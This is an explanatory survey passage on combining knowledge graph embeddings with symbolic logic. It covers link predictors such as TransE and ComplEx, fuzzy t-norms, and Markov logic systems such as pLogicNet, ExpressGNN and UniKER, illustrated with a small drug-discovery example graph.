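# Combining neural embeddings with symbolic logic for reasoning: hybrid and neural mechanisms, pre-trained and jointly trained

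## Reasoning with missing and false facts, and the two design choices

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that a program can search and follow from one item to the next. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, wonAward, Nobel Prize in Physics). Logic notation puts the relation first, as in wonAward(Marie Curie, Nobel Prize in Physics). In a drawing of the graph, entities are points and facts are labelled arrows between them. Wikidata, DBpedia, Freebase and YAGO are large graphs of general knowledge, and biologists and technology companies keep their own. "Knowledge base" is the older name for much the same thing, and *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses the two terms as synonyms. Many graphs also have an ontology, a schema that arranges entities into classes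 (every physicist is a scientist) and sometimes restricts which classes a relation can connect.

Reasoning over a knowledge graph means deriving facts that nobody entered, or answering questions that require several facts. Symbolic reasoners apply logic to the stored facts, so their conclusions are exact and a person can check each step. Embedding methods learn a vector, a list of numbers, for every entity and relation, and use the vectors to guess which further facts are plausible. They can suggest facts that logic cannot derive, but it is hard to see why a model made a particular guess. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built many systems that combine the two, because real graphs lack many true facts and contain some false ones.

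### Rules, queries and a small example

A rule states that a conclusion holds whenever its conditions hold. Most are written as Horn rules, H ← B1 ∧ … ∧ Bn, where ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if", and each letter stands for an atom, which is a relation with variables or entities in its slots. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023) gives the example friends(X, Y) ← likes(X, Y) ∧ likes(Y, X). Given likes(alice, bob) and likes(bob, alice), a reasoner substitutes alice for X and bob for Y and concludes friends(alice, bob). Experts write some rules by hand or encode them in an ontology, and programs such as AMIE mine others from regularities in the graph. Few rules about the world hold without exception, so many systems attach a weight or a probability to each rule. For example, someone born in Athens usually has Greek nationality but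 need not, a case adapted from *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016).

A complex query asks for the entities that meet several conditions at once. *Neural Graph Reasoning* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of which universities employ the Turing Award winners in deep learning. In logic, the answers are every U for which there exists a V with win(TuringAward, V) ∧ field(DeepLearning, V) ∧ university(V, U). V is an intermediate variable because the system has to find suitable people to identify the universities, but those people are not part of the answer. The body of a rule is also a query of this kind.

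A small example has a disease t, two proteins p1 and p2, and three drugs d1, d2 and d3. The graph holds five facts: assoc(t, p1), linked(t, p2), interacts(p1, d1), interacts(p2, d2) and interacts(p1, d3). The last one is false. A sixth fact, assoc(t, p2), is true but missing from the graph, which records only the vaguer linked(t, p2). The task is to find every drug D that satisfies assoc(t, P) ∧ interacts(P, D) for some protein P. (The rule treatedBy(T, D) ← assoc(T, P) ∧ interacts(P, D) applies the same conditions to any disease T and would present the answers as treatments.) The correct answers are d1 and d2. A lookup follows the only assoc arrow from t to p1, then the interacts arrows from p1, and returns d1 and d3, so it misses d2 and wrongly includes d3.

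Researchers label queries by shape, using p for a step along a relation (a projection), i for an intersection and u for a union. The drug question is a 2p query. The Turing Award question is an ip query because two conditions identify the people and one more step leads to the universities.

| Code | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | one step | Which proteins have an assoc arrow from t? |
| 2p | two steps in a row | Which drugs interact with such a protein? |
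| 3p | three steps in a row | Which companies make such a drug? |
| 2i, 3i | two or three conditions on the answer | Which drugs interact with both p1 and p2? |
| ip | an intersection, then a step | Which drugs interact with a protein that both t and a second disease share? |
| pi | a two-step chain that meets another condition | Which drugs interact with a protein of t, and also with p2? |
| 2u | either of two conditions | Which drugs interact with p1 or with p2? |
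| up | a union, then a step | Which drugs interact with a protein of t or of a second disease? |

Five more codes (2in, 3in, inp, pni, pin) contain an n for "not". All of these query shapes are trees: branches start from known entities and merge until one answer variable remains. Trees cannot express some ordinary questions. For example, a tree query can find people who are a roommate of some Stanford student and a classmate of some Stanford student, but it cannot require both to be the same student. In 2023, Ren and colleagues knew of no neural system that handled such queries faithfully.

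### Why graphs have gaps and errors

Knowledge graphs are missing many facts. In Freebase, 93.8% of people had no place of birth and 78.5% had no nationality, according to 2009 figures collected by Ren and colleagues. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) puts the nationality figure at 75% and adds that 60% of people in DBpedia lack a birthplace. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) reports that in 2016 Wikidata listed a father for only 2% of its people, though everyone has one. These figures are old and the graphs have grown since, but they concern basic biographical facts, which one would expect to be the best covered.

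Razniewski and colleagues trace the gaps to several causes. The websites and books used to build a graph are themselves incomplete, and some sources exist only in print or on pages that crawlers don't reach. Programs that extract facts from text miss many of them, and the best found about 75% of the relations in TACRED, a standard test collection. Human editors run out of time. Razniewski and colleagues define recall as the fraction of statements in an ideal graph, one containing every true statement in the domain, that also appear in the real graph. For some relations, such as hobbies, it is unclear what the ideal graph should contain. We know that Albert Einstein played the violin, for example, but there is no complete list of anyone's hobbies.

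Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats an absent fact as false, which suits a payroll database. Under the open-world assumption, which most web-scale graphs adopt, it treats the fact as unknown. Closed-world reasoning therefore treats true facts as false when they are missing from the data, while open-world reasoning can never answer "no", because a missing fact might be true. A plain lookup is closed-world in practice, since it returns only the facts it finds.

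Missing facts do more harm when a query chains several conditions, because a lookup reaches an answer only if every link on the path is in the graph. If a graph held 80% of the true facts and the gaps fell at random, a single-step lookup would find 80% of the right answers, but a given two-step path would be complete with probability 0.64 and a three-step path with probability 0.51. An answer that several paths reach is more likely to be found. When a query contains "not", gaps also produce wrong answers. For example, a lookup for laureates who are not US citizens will return every American laureate whose citizenship is missing from the graph.

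Errors get in by many of the same routes. Extraction programs misread text, and DeLong and colleagues list misinformation and mistaken assumptions among the sources of false entries. Razniewski and colleagues acknowledge that large graphs contain errors but assume correctness in order to study gaps, a common simplification in this literature. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) ran a series of checks on about 600,000 distinct triples for some 11,000 entities, and found that a small set of properties accounted for a large share of the invalid ones. The study was looking for triples suitable for turning into sentences, so some of those it rejected are probably malformed rather than untrue. If real errors are also concentrated in a few relations, experiments that scatter artificial errors evenly over a graph pose a somewhat different problem from the one users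 face.

A symbolic reasoner treats a false fact the same way as a true one. In the example, its output doesn't distinguish d3 from d1, because both rest on two stored facts and both count as proven. An ontology helps only where the error contradicts something. A schema that requires interacts to run from proteins to drugs would catch interacts(p1, t), but not interacts(p1, d3), which has the right types. If rules then use the answer as a premise, the mistake spreads. In *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Logics and Embeddings*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) list this inability to cope with noise as one of three weaknesses of purely symbolic reasoning, along with the labour of writing the rules and the computation needed to run complex logics on large graphs.

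### Embeddings that score a single triple

A link predictor is a model that uses embeddings to rate how plausible a triple is, whether or not the graph contains it. One of the simplest is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced in 2013. It treats a relation as a movement through space. If **h**, **r** and **t** are the vectors of head, relation and tail, a true triple should satisfy **h** + **r** ≈ **t**, and the score is the distance

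‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖,

so that a smaller value means a more plausible triple. To guess a missing protein for the disease in the example, one adds the vector of assoc to the vector of the disease and sees which proteins lie nearby.

This geometry causes problems when triples fit perfectly. If the disease has two proteins, both must sit at the same point, and the model can't distinguish them. If a relation is symmetric, like marriage, then **h** + **r** = **t** and **t** + **r** = **h**, so 2**r** = 0 and the two spouses also sit at the same point. In practice the fit is only approximate, so the model still works, but less accurately.

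ComplEx, the model of Trouillon and colleagues, avoids the symmetry problem by using complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of i, the square root of −1). Entities and relations become vectors of K complex numbers, and the score of a triple r(s, o) is

φ(r, s, o) = Re( Σₖ wₖ · sₖ · ōₖ ),

where w, s and o are the vectors of relation, subject and object, Re takes the real part, and the bar flips the sign of the imaginary part. That flip makes the order of the entities count. Take K = 1, s = 1, o = i and w = i. The score is Re(i · 1 · (−i)) = 1. Swap subject and object and it becomes Re(i · i · 1) = −1. So when the relation vector is purely imaginary, r(s, o) and r(o, s) get opposite scores, which suits "older than". When the relation vector is real, the two scores are always equal, which suits "married to". Relations in between mix the two behaviours. A sigmoid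 function then squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1, to serve as the estimated probability that the triple is true.

Training needs both true and false triples, but the graph contains only facts believed to be true. The standard method is to corrupt a stored triple by replacing its subject or object with a random entity, and label the result false. ComplEx then minimizes the sum of log(1 + exp(−Y · φ)) over all examples, where Y is 1 for a stored triple and −1 for a corrupted one, plus a penalty on large vectors. This raises the scores of stored triples and lowers those of corrupted ones. Using more corrupted triples improves accuracy up to a point. On FB15K, a benchmark from Freebase, Trouillon and colleagues measured a ranking accuracy (the MRR explained below) of 0.737 with 100 corrupted triples per stored triple, and a lower value with 200.

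Missing and false facts in the graph both affect this procedure. Replacing p1 with p2 in assoc(t, p1) gives assoc(t, p2), a true fact missing from the graph, and training lowers its score as if it were false. Training also raises the score of the false fact interacts(p1, d3), because it is in the graph and counts as a positive example. A link predictor gets such cases right only when regularities in the rest of the graph outweigh this direct evidence.

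The choice of scoring function makes a large difference. In a comparison by Trouillon and colleagues, ComplEx reached an MRR of 0.692 on FB15K, against 0.380 for TransE. On WN18, a graph of relations between words, the scores were 0.941 and 0.454, and on its symmetric relation "similar to" they were 1.000 and 0.244. The WN18 scores are inflated, however, because the graph also contains the inverse of each hierarchical relation, so a model can answer many test questions by reversing a training fact.

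### Truth values between 0 and 1

A link predictor scores one triple at a time, so answering the drug question requires combining scores. Classical logic cannot combine scores such as 0.7 and 0.8 because its only truth values are true and false. Fuzzy logic allows any truth value from 0 to 1 and replaces "and" with a t-norm, a function ⊤(x, y) that does not depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, never decreases when an input increases, and returns x when y is 1. The product t-norm is x · y, and the minimum (or Gödel) t-norm is min(x, y). The corresponding functions for "or" are x + y − x · y and max(x, y), and "not" is usually 1 − x.

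Suppose that a link predictor trained on the example graph gives assoc(t, p1) a score of 0.9 and assoc(t, p2) 0.7, and on the drug side gives interacts(p1, d1) 0.9, interacts(p2, d2) 0.8 and the false interacts(p1, d3) 0.4. Every other assoc or interacts triple scores 0.1. Each drug then has one path from the disease that matters:

| Drug | Path | Scores | Product | Minimum | Lookup returns it | Truly an answer |
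|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | t, p1, d1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| d2 | t, p2, d2 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| d3 | t, p1, d3 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.4 | yes | no |

Both t-norms score the two right answers above the wrong one. The product falls with every uncertain step, so three links at 0.9 score about 0.73. The minimum depends only on the weakest link, so a chain of 0.9 links scores 0.9 however long it is. The choice of logic can matter a good deal. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) uses the example that happiness requires a coffee or a publication. If both have truth value 0.5, "coffee or publication" is 0.5 in Gödel logic, 0.75 in product logic, and fully true in a third system, Łukasiewicz logic, which adds the values.

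Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth, whereas ComplEx outputs a degree of belief in a fact that is either true or false. Multiplying two of these beliefs gives the probability that both facts hold only if the facts are independent, and facts about the same protein seldom are. Most systems in this field multiply anyway, and use the results to rank answers rather than as calibrated probabilities.

The scores in the table also depend on a design choice. The link predictor can override the graph, so interacts(p1, d3) scores only 0.4 even though it is a stored fact. A more cautious design might give every stored fact the value 1 and use the predictor only for absent ones. Then d1 scores 1, d2 scores 0.7 · 1 = 0.7, and d3 scores 1. This recovers the missing answer, d2, but the false one, d3, now ties for first place. A system can fill gaps just by adding facts to the graph, but to handle errors it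 must be able to lower the scores of stored facts. A design that does the first well may not do the second at all.

### How benchmarks score the answers

Tests of these systems rank every entity as a possible answer and record the ranks of the correct ones. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over the correct answers. Hits@k is the share of correct answers ranked in the top k, where k is usually 1, 3 or 10. If three correct answers rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.53 and Hits@3 is 2/3. Niu and colleagues point out that the plain average rank is less useful because a few very bad ranks dominate it. The usual "filtered" versions of these metrics remove the other known correct answers before ranking each one, so that one correct answer does not lower another's rank.

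To test complex query answering, researchers hide part of a graph, train on the rest, and test on queries whose answers change when the hidden part is restored. Ren and colleagues distinguish easy answers, which a lookup in the visible graph can find, from hard answers, which need at least one hidden link. Standard scores count only hard answers. In the drug example, d2 is a hard answer even though only one of its two links is missing.

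This protocol tests how well a system copes with missing facts, but not with false ones. The benchmark treats its full graph as true, so a false fact such as interacts(p1, d3) would make d3 an easy correct answer. The filter would then remove d3 from the list, and a system could rank it first without penalty. The test graphs also have gaps, so some predictions scored as wrong are right. Ren and colleagues cite experiments on single-link prediction suggesting that an apparent MRR of 0.4 might correspond to 0.9 on the complete graph. Comparisons between systems on the same test remain informative, but the absolute scores are a weaker guide to how often a system is right than they appear to be.

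### Two choices in combining them

Logic and embeddings have been combined in so many ways that the field has no settled classification. De Smet and De Raedt complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems without an accepted formal definition of what they have in common. DeLong and colleagues sort the systems for knowledge graphs by architecture: some run logic and learning in sequence, some train embeddings under logical constraints, and some learn the rules themselves. The survey by Zhang and colleagues first separates systems in which logic improves embeddings, for instance by using rules to generate extra training triples, from systems in which embeddings improve logical reasoning. The second group is the one that matters for reasoning with missing and false facts, and the survey's fourth section classifies it by, among other things, two design choices.

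One design choice is where inference happens. In a hybrid mechanism, embeddings supply scores or candidates, but the system still reasons over symbols (named entities, relations and rules), so its output can show that it reached d2 through the protein p2. In a neural mechanism, every inference happens in vector space, and the intermediate result is a vector instead of a named protein. Zhang and colleagues note that people can understand such a result only if someone finds a way to interpret the vector, which is usually difficult. Fuzzy sets fall between the two. A fuzzy set gives every entity in the graph a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so it consists of numbers, but each number belongs to a named entity that a person can look up.

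The other choice concerns timing, and the survey calls its options "pre" and "joint". Zhang and colleagues use "pre" for systems that apply the embeddings before the logical reasoning starts, for example to shortlist candidate facts, and "joint" for systems that apply them during the reasoning. From here on, the terms refer to training instead. In pre-integration, the embeddings are trained first and then frozen before the logic uses them. In joint integration, the logical steps take part in training, so the error from a wrong answer to a whole question is used to correct the embeddings.

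The two senses often agree, but they classify a system differently if it trains a link predictor, freezes it, and then consults it at every step of a query. The survey counts such a system as joint because it uses the embeddings during reasoning. By the training sense it is pre-trained, because the embeddings learn nothing from the reasoning. One example is CQD, a 2021 system that applies t-norms to a pre-trained ComplEx model, which the survey lists as joint and neural.

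The training sense is preferable because it marks a practical difference. A frozen link predictor needs only single triples to learn from, and it can be used for any question the logic can express. But it gets no feedback when scores that are good enough individually combine badly. Joint training can correct this, but it needs example questions with known answers. In the standard setup, as Ren and colleagues describe it, systems train on ten query shapes and are tested on fourteen, so the test partly measures whether the training carries over to unseen shapes. Errors in the graph are a further risk. The example answers come from the same graph, so joint training would teach a system that d3 is correct.

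Applied to the drug question, the two choices give four kinds of system:

| | Hybrid: inference over named entities | Neural: inference in vector space |
|---|---|---|
| Pre: embeddings trained first, then frozen | A finished link predictor proposes assoc(t, p2), and a symbolic engine joins it with interacts(p2, d2) | Frozen vectors for t and assoc yield a vector for the unknown protein, and a further step leads from there to the drugs |
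| Joint: logic takes part in training | Proofs run over named facts, and a wrong final answer adjusts the vectors that scored each step | One vector or region stands for all proteins of t, and training on whole questions shapes it |

Zhang and colleagues report that one of these four combinations, pre and neural, was empty. The joint systems they reviewed included both hybrid and neural mechanisms, while the pre systems were all hybrid; one of these, for example, uses TransE to narrow down the facts that a Markov logic engine has to consider. This result nearly follows from the survey's definitions, so it is weaker as an empirical finding than it looks. A system that reasons in vector space uses embeddings during the reasoning, which makes it joint by definition, so a pre system has to reason symbolically. If "pre" refers only to how the embeddings are trained, the combination is possible,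 since one can train vectors on single triples, freeze them, and carry out every later step in vector space. Whether any existing system does this depends on how strictly one reads "neural", because a system such as CQD may keep scores for named entities at the intermediate steps.

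## Markov logic with embeddings: filtering first or training in a loop

Two of the four combinations in the last table leave inference to a symbolic engine. Both have used Markov logic, a method for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. INS-ES finishes training its embeddings before applying any rules, whereas pLogicNet alternates between training embeddings and training rules, so comparing them shows fairly directly what the timing of training changes.

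### Weighted rules and their groundings

Markov logic attaches a weight to each rule, and breaking a rule makes a situation less probable instead of impossible. DeLong and colleagues adapt a textbook example with two people, A and B, and two rules: vegans are healthy (weight 1.3), and friends are either both vegan or both not (weight 0.7). Replacing a rule's variables with named entities produces a grounding, such as Vegan(A) ⇒ Healthy(A). The health rule has two groundings. The friendship rule has four, because both its variables can stand for the same person.

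A world is a choice of true or false for every possible fact. This example has eight possible facts (two about being vegan, two about health, four about friendship) and therefore 2⁸ = 256 worlds. The probability of a world x is

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(x) ),

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(x) is the number of its groundings that are true in x, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all worlds, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Consider the world where A and B are vegan, unhealthy and friendless. Both groundings of the health rule fail. All four groundings of the friendship rule hold, because an implication with a false condition counts as true. The exponent is therefore 4 · 0.7 = 2.8, and the probability comes to about 0.00055. If the two people were healthy, two more groundings would hold and the world would be exp(2.6) ≈ 13.5 times as probable.

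Computing Z exactly means summing over every world. The drug graph has six entities and, counting treatedBy, four relations, which makes 144 possible triples. The graph stores five of them and the other 139 are unknown, so there are 2¹³⁹ worlds, or about 7 · 10⁴¹. Sampling methods avoid the sum by starting from some world and revising one fact at a time. To revise a fact, a sampler needs only the facts that share a grounding with it, known as its Markov blanket.

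The number of groundings then becomes the obstacle, because a rule with v variables has Mᵛ groundings on a graph with M entities. One rule for Cora, a dataset of citations used to test duplicate detection, is that two citations probably refer to the same paper if their authors match. The rule has four variables (two citations and two author names), so it has about 200 billion groundings on a part of Cora with 670 entities. In *Efficient Probabilistic Logic Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) count 621 billion groundings for all the rules on that part, and 679 billion for 509 rules on FB15K-237, a benchmark from Freebase with 14,541 entities. (This is not the Zhang group that wrote the survey.) All five established inference methods they ran on Cora exceeded either 24 hours or the machine's memory, unless the researchers assumed that missing facts were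 false.

Besides being slow, Markov logic has rules that provide no evidence about a missing fact that no grounding reaches. Qu and Tang (2019), in *Probabilistic Logic Neural Networks for Reasoning*, report that Markov logic alone gets an MRR of only 0.098 on FB15K-237, compared with 0.326 for a plain TransE model.

### Filtering candidates before inference

Embeddings can score a candidate fact with little computation, and INS-ES uses them to choose which candidates the rules consider. *Large-scale Knowledge Base Completion* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a graph that lacks Barack Obama's mother. A Markov logic engine would have to evaluate every person in the graph, or at least every woman, to find the one correct answer. INS-ES first scores the candidates with TransE and keeps only the best. A sampling algorithm then runs Markov logic inference on this short list,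 using the TransE scores as a prior that favours the more plausible candidates. The embeddings therefore affect both the shortlist and the inference, but the rules never change the embeddings.

The method raised Hits@1 on FB15K from 32.9% to 71.7%. Its short lists probably contain very few of the entities, since *Mining Inference Formulas by Goal-Directed Random Walks* (Wei, Zhao and Liu, 2016) reuses the filter and keeps 100 of the 14,951 entities on FB15K and 500 of the 40,943 on WN18.

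If the filter drops a true fact, no later step can recover it. Suppose the drug graph came with a high-weight rule assoc(T, P) ← linked(T, P). Because the graph stores linked(t, p2), the rule would strongly support the missing fact assoc(t, p2). But if the filter kept only the best-scoring candidate for assoc(t, ?), it would keep p1, at 0.9, and drop p2, at 0.7. The rule engine would never evaluate assoc(t, p2), and d2 would drop out too. Facts with few similar neighbours in the graph are the most likely to score badly in TransE, and they are also the facts for which a rule would be most useful.

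The filter therefore sets an upper limit on accuracy. INS-ES could answer 71.7% of the questions correctly only if TransE kept the right answer on the list at least that often. This is plausible for a list of 100, since TransE ranks the right answer in the top ten 47% of the time in the 2016 paper's results. The reported numbers can also hide this limit. The 2016 paper gives a mean rank on FB15K of 25 for its own method and 125 for TransE, but the two are not comparable because it averages its own ranks only within the short list. Its Hits@10 of 74.8%, against 47.1% for TransE, is the fairer comparison.

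Wei and colleagues also expected the filter to remove wrong candidates that mislead the inference. Filtering helps with implausible conclusions but does nothing about a false stored fact such as interacts(p1, d3), which the rules can still use as a premise.

### Training the embeddings and the rule weights in turn

pLogicNet, the system of Qu and Tang, gives embeddings and rules a chance to correct each other. It starts by searching the graph for rules of four simple shapes: composition (two relations in a row imply a third), inverse, symmetric, and subrelation (being born in a place implies living there). It keeps a rule if enough of the triples that it derives are already in the graph. The threshold ranges from 10% to 60%, depending on the dataset and the shape.

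The system needs rule weights w that make the stored facts O as probable as possible. Calculating that probability directly would mean summing over all combinations of the hidden facts H, so pLogicNet maximizes a lower bound on it:

log p(O) ≥ E_q[ log p(O, H) − log q(H) ].

Here p is the Markov logic distribution, q is an approximate distribution over the hidden facts, and E_q is the average over q. The two sides are equal when q matches the Markov logic distribution over H given O. In pLogicNet, q is an embedding model, TransE by default, which gives each hidden triple its own probability σ(γ − ‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖), where σ is the sigmoid function and γ is a constant. It improves the bound by alternating two steps, an approach called variational expectation–maximization (EM).

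In the E-step, the rule weights stay fixed and the embeddings learn from the rules. For each hidden triple, the system collects its Markov blanket. It treats stored facts in the blanket as true and samples each hidden triple there as true or false, with the probability the embedding model gives it. The system then uses the rules to compute a probability for the original triple. If that probability is at least 0.7 (the setting for the two Freebase datasets), the triple becomes a positive training example, and otherwise a negative one. The stored facts also serve as positive examples.

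In the drug example, let the rule treatedBy(T, D) ← assoc(T, P) ∧ interacts(P, D) have weight 1.5. A grounding fails only when its conditions hold and its conclusion doesn't, so each protein that satisfies both conditions makes "treatedBy is false" less probable. With k such proteins, the rule gives

P(treatedBy(t, D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 · k)).

For d3, the conditions assoc(t, p1) and interacts(p1, d3) are both in the graph, so k = 1 and the probability is about 0.82, the same as for the correct answer d1. For d2, the graph holds interacts(p2, d2) but not assoc(t, p2), which the embedding model rates at 0.7. The missing fact is therefore true in 70% of draws, where the probability is 0.82. In the rest, k = 0 and the probability is 0.5, because the rule gives no evidence either way. The average is 0.7 · 0.82 + 0.3 · 0.5 ≈ 0.72. The embeddings make it possible to find d2, a true answer that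 a lookup would miss, but the false answer d3 still scores higher because its premises count as certain. d3 also passes the 0.7 threshold in every round, so the embeddings are trained on treatedBy(t, d3) as a fact.

In the M-step, the embeddings stay fixed and the rule weights change. For each triple that a rule applies to, pLogicNet subtracts the rules' probability from a target and changes the weight in proportion to the difference. The target is 1 for a stored triple and the embedding model's probability for a hidden one. Suppose the embedding model gives treatedBy(t, d1) a probability of 0.9 and still gives treatedBy(t, d3) a low one, 0.4. The differences are 0.08 and −0.42, which add up to −0.34. With a step size of 0.1, the rule's weight falls from 1.5 to about 1.47, and its probabilities for d1 and d3 both fall from 0.82 to 0.81. The low probability for one drug has weakened the rule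 for every disease and drug, while the stored fact that caused the problem, interacts(p1, d3), stays at 1 because pLogicNet can learn that a rule is unreliable but not that a stored fact is.

The next E-step uses the new weight. The loop converges after two or three rounds. The final score of a triple is q + λ · p, where q is the embedding model's probability and p is the rules' probability.

The system fills gaps less well than this calculation suggests. A benchmark graph has too many hidden triples to process, so H contains only those that some rule derives entirely from stored facts. H therefore includes treatedBy(t, d3) but not treatedBy(t, d2), whose premise is missing. For triples outside H, pLogicNet sets the rules' probability to 0.5, so the ranking of d2 depends on the embeddings alone.

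### What the loop adds on benchmarks

Qu and Tang tested pLogicNet on predicting single triples. FB15K-237 and WN18RR are harder versions of FB15K and WN18, with most of the redundant inverse relations removed. The table gives filtered MRR.

| Method | FB15K | WN18 | FB15K-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov logic alone | 0.321 | 0.657 | 0.098 | 0.259 |
| TransE alone | 0.730 | 0.772 | 0.326 | 0.223 |
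| ComplEx alone (published figures) | 0.692 | 0.941 | 0.247 | 0.44 |
| pLogicNet, scoring with q only | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.330 | 0.230 |
| pLogicNet, scoring with q and the rules | 0.844 | 0.945 | 0.332 | 0.441 |

The loop beats TransE on every graph, but most of the gain on Freebase disappears when the redundant relations are removed. On FB15K, inverse rules alone lift TransE from 0.730 to 0.813. On FB15K-237, the full system gains only 0.006, and composition rules alone (0.335) do slightly better than all four rule shapes together. The score nearly doubles on WN18RR mostly because TransE handles symmetric relations badly. TransE ranks the right answer first only 1.3% of the time on that graph, while ComplEx reaches 0.44 without rules. λ is 100 on the two WordNet graphs and 0.5 on the Freebase ones, so on WordNet the rules almost entirely determine the ranking wherever they apply.

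Rules add less when the embedding model is stronger. With RotatE, which represents relations as rotations, the gain shrinks to 0.018 on FB15K (from 0.797 to 0.815) and to 0.001 on WN18. Qu and Tang attribute this to RotatE already capturing most of the important rules implicitly. Better training alone raised TransE's score on FB15K from 0.380, in an older comparison by Trouillon and colleagues, to 0.730 in Qu and Tang's, which is a larger gain than any from adding rules.

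The evidence for learning the rule weights is a comparison with RUGE and NNE-AER, two earlier systems that take weights from a rule miner and keep them fixed. Using the same embedding model (ComplEx) and the same rule shapes as each system, pLogicNet scored 0.786 on FB15K against RUGE's 0.768, and 0.827 against NNE-AER's 0.803. The systems differ in other ways too, so the learned weights may not account for the whole gap.

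The rules also introduce errors. By the third round on FB15K, they had labelled 76,268 hidden triples as true, up from 64,929 in the first, and precision stayed at 79%. At that rate, about 16,000 of the extra training examples were wrong, though a few may be true facts missing from the benchmark.

### Replacing the lookup table with a graph network

TransE stores a separate vector for every entity. Zhang and colleagues' ExpressGNN keeps the Markov logic and the EM loop but computes most of each entity's representation with a graph neural network, which builds an entity's vector by repeatedly combining the vectors of its neighbours. The network uses the same parameters for every entity, so its size doesn't grow with the graph. It runs on the knowledge graph, which is much smaller than the network of groundings, and training processes the groundings in random batches.

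A graph network produces identical vectors for some entities that the rules would distinguish, so ExpressGNN adds a short trainable vector for each entity. On Cora, the graph network alone had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Adding four trainable numbers per entity raised this to 0.60, about the same as the 0.58 of a model with 64 trainable numbers per entity and no graph network.

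Zhang and colleagues also prove that two hidden facts have the same probability under every Markov logic network exactly when their entities occupy equivalent positions in the graph. The drugs d1 and d3 each have one arrow, from p1, and swapping them leaves the drug graph unchanged, so no set of general rules, however weighted, can rank d1 above d3. Only more facts about the two drugs could separate them, and a link predictor trained on this small graph would need such facts too.

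ExpressGNN's clearest advantage is speed. On five small datasets about a university department, inference took 5 to 20 minutes, compared with 18 to 178 minutes for the fastest established method. Its accuracy was better on all five but low, between 0.06 and 0.19. On Cora it averaged 0.64, while the other methods could not finish. Those methods do finish if one treats missing facts as false, and the best of them then averages 0.68. Zhang and colleagues point out that the makers of these datasets collected them in a way that suits this assumption, which would not hold for a graph like Freebase.

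On FB15K-237, ExpressGNN's reported MRR was 0.49 and its Hits@10 was 60.8%, against 0.34 and 53.1% for RotatE. In another test, where the relations in the test questions never appeared in the training examples, the embedding models had an MRR of at most 0.013, while ExpressGNN reached 0.185.

These numbers need some caution because the paper is inconsistent about the source of the rules. According to the main text, a rule-learning program called Neural LP mined them from the training set, but the appendix says it mined "the full data". If that included the test facts, the rules would carry information about the answers. In the test with unseen relations, the rules for those relations must have come from outside the training examples, because a program can't learn rules that conclude a relation from data in which that relation never occurs.

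### Hard rules and a graph that changes

All these systems approximate the logic. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2021) object in *UniKER* that pLogicNet and ExpressGNN lose much of it by working on samples of hidden facts or groundings. UniKER drops the rule weights, treats every rule as strict, and accepts only Horn rules. Such rules can't contradict one another, since they would all be satisfied if every triple were true. Forward chaining finds the smallest set of additional facts that satisfies them. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the graph, and repeats until nothing new appears. It is fast because it processes only the groundings whose conditions hold.

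Forward chaining by itself can neither fill a gap nor spot an error. UniKER alternates it with embeddings, usually for two to four rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. Run forward chaining and add everything that it derives to the graph.
2. Train the embeddings on the enlarged graph. The negative examples come only from triples that the rules did not derive.
3. Delete the lowest-scoring θ percent of the triples, whether stored or derived.
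4. Look for groundings with exactly one missing condition, score the missing triple, and add it if the score exceeds a threshold Ψ.

On the drug graph, chaining first derives treatedBy(t, d1) and treatedBy(t, d3). Of the 137 triples still unknown, 15 are the only missing condition of some grounding. One of these is assoc(t, p2), because interacts(p2, d2) is already in the graph. If assoc(t, p2) scores 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, UniKER adds it, and the next round of chaining derives treatedBy(t, d2). pLogicNet's rules never derive this triple, since they start only from stored facts. However, the first round of embedding training may draw assoc(t, p2) as a negative example and push its score below the threshold, in which case UniKER would not add it.

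Unlike pLogicNet, UniKER can remove a stored fact, such as interacts(p1, d3), if its score is among the lowest. But the conclusion treatedBy(t, d3) entered the graph in step 1, before the deletion, and the algorithm does not withdraw conclusions when it deletes their premises. The conclusion stays unless its own score is also among the lowest, and the embeddings have just trained on it as a positive example. A later section covers Cheng and colleagues' tests of UniKER on graphs with injected errors.

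When rules are applied strictly, their quality is critical. Wei, Zhao and Liu found that more than 90% of the high-confidence rules that random walks mined from Freebase were noise, including one stating that people of the same gender speak the same language. Weights would reduce the influence of such a rule over time, whereas forward chaining applies it in full. UniKER limits the effect of bad rules by using few rules. *Transductive Data Augmentation with Relational Path Rule Mining for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2021) calls this a cautious approach that admits only highly reliable rules. It rates UniKER's accuracy as comparable to that of the best methods of the time, while Cheng and colleagues call UniKER superior to those methods.

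### Later rule-based and embedding models

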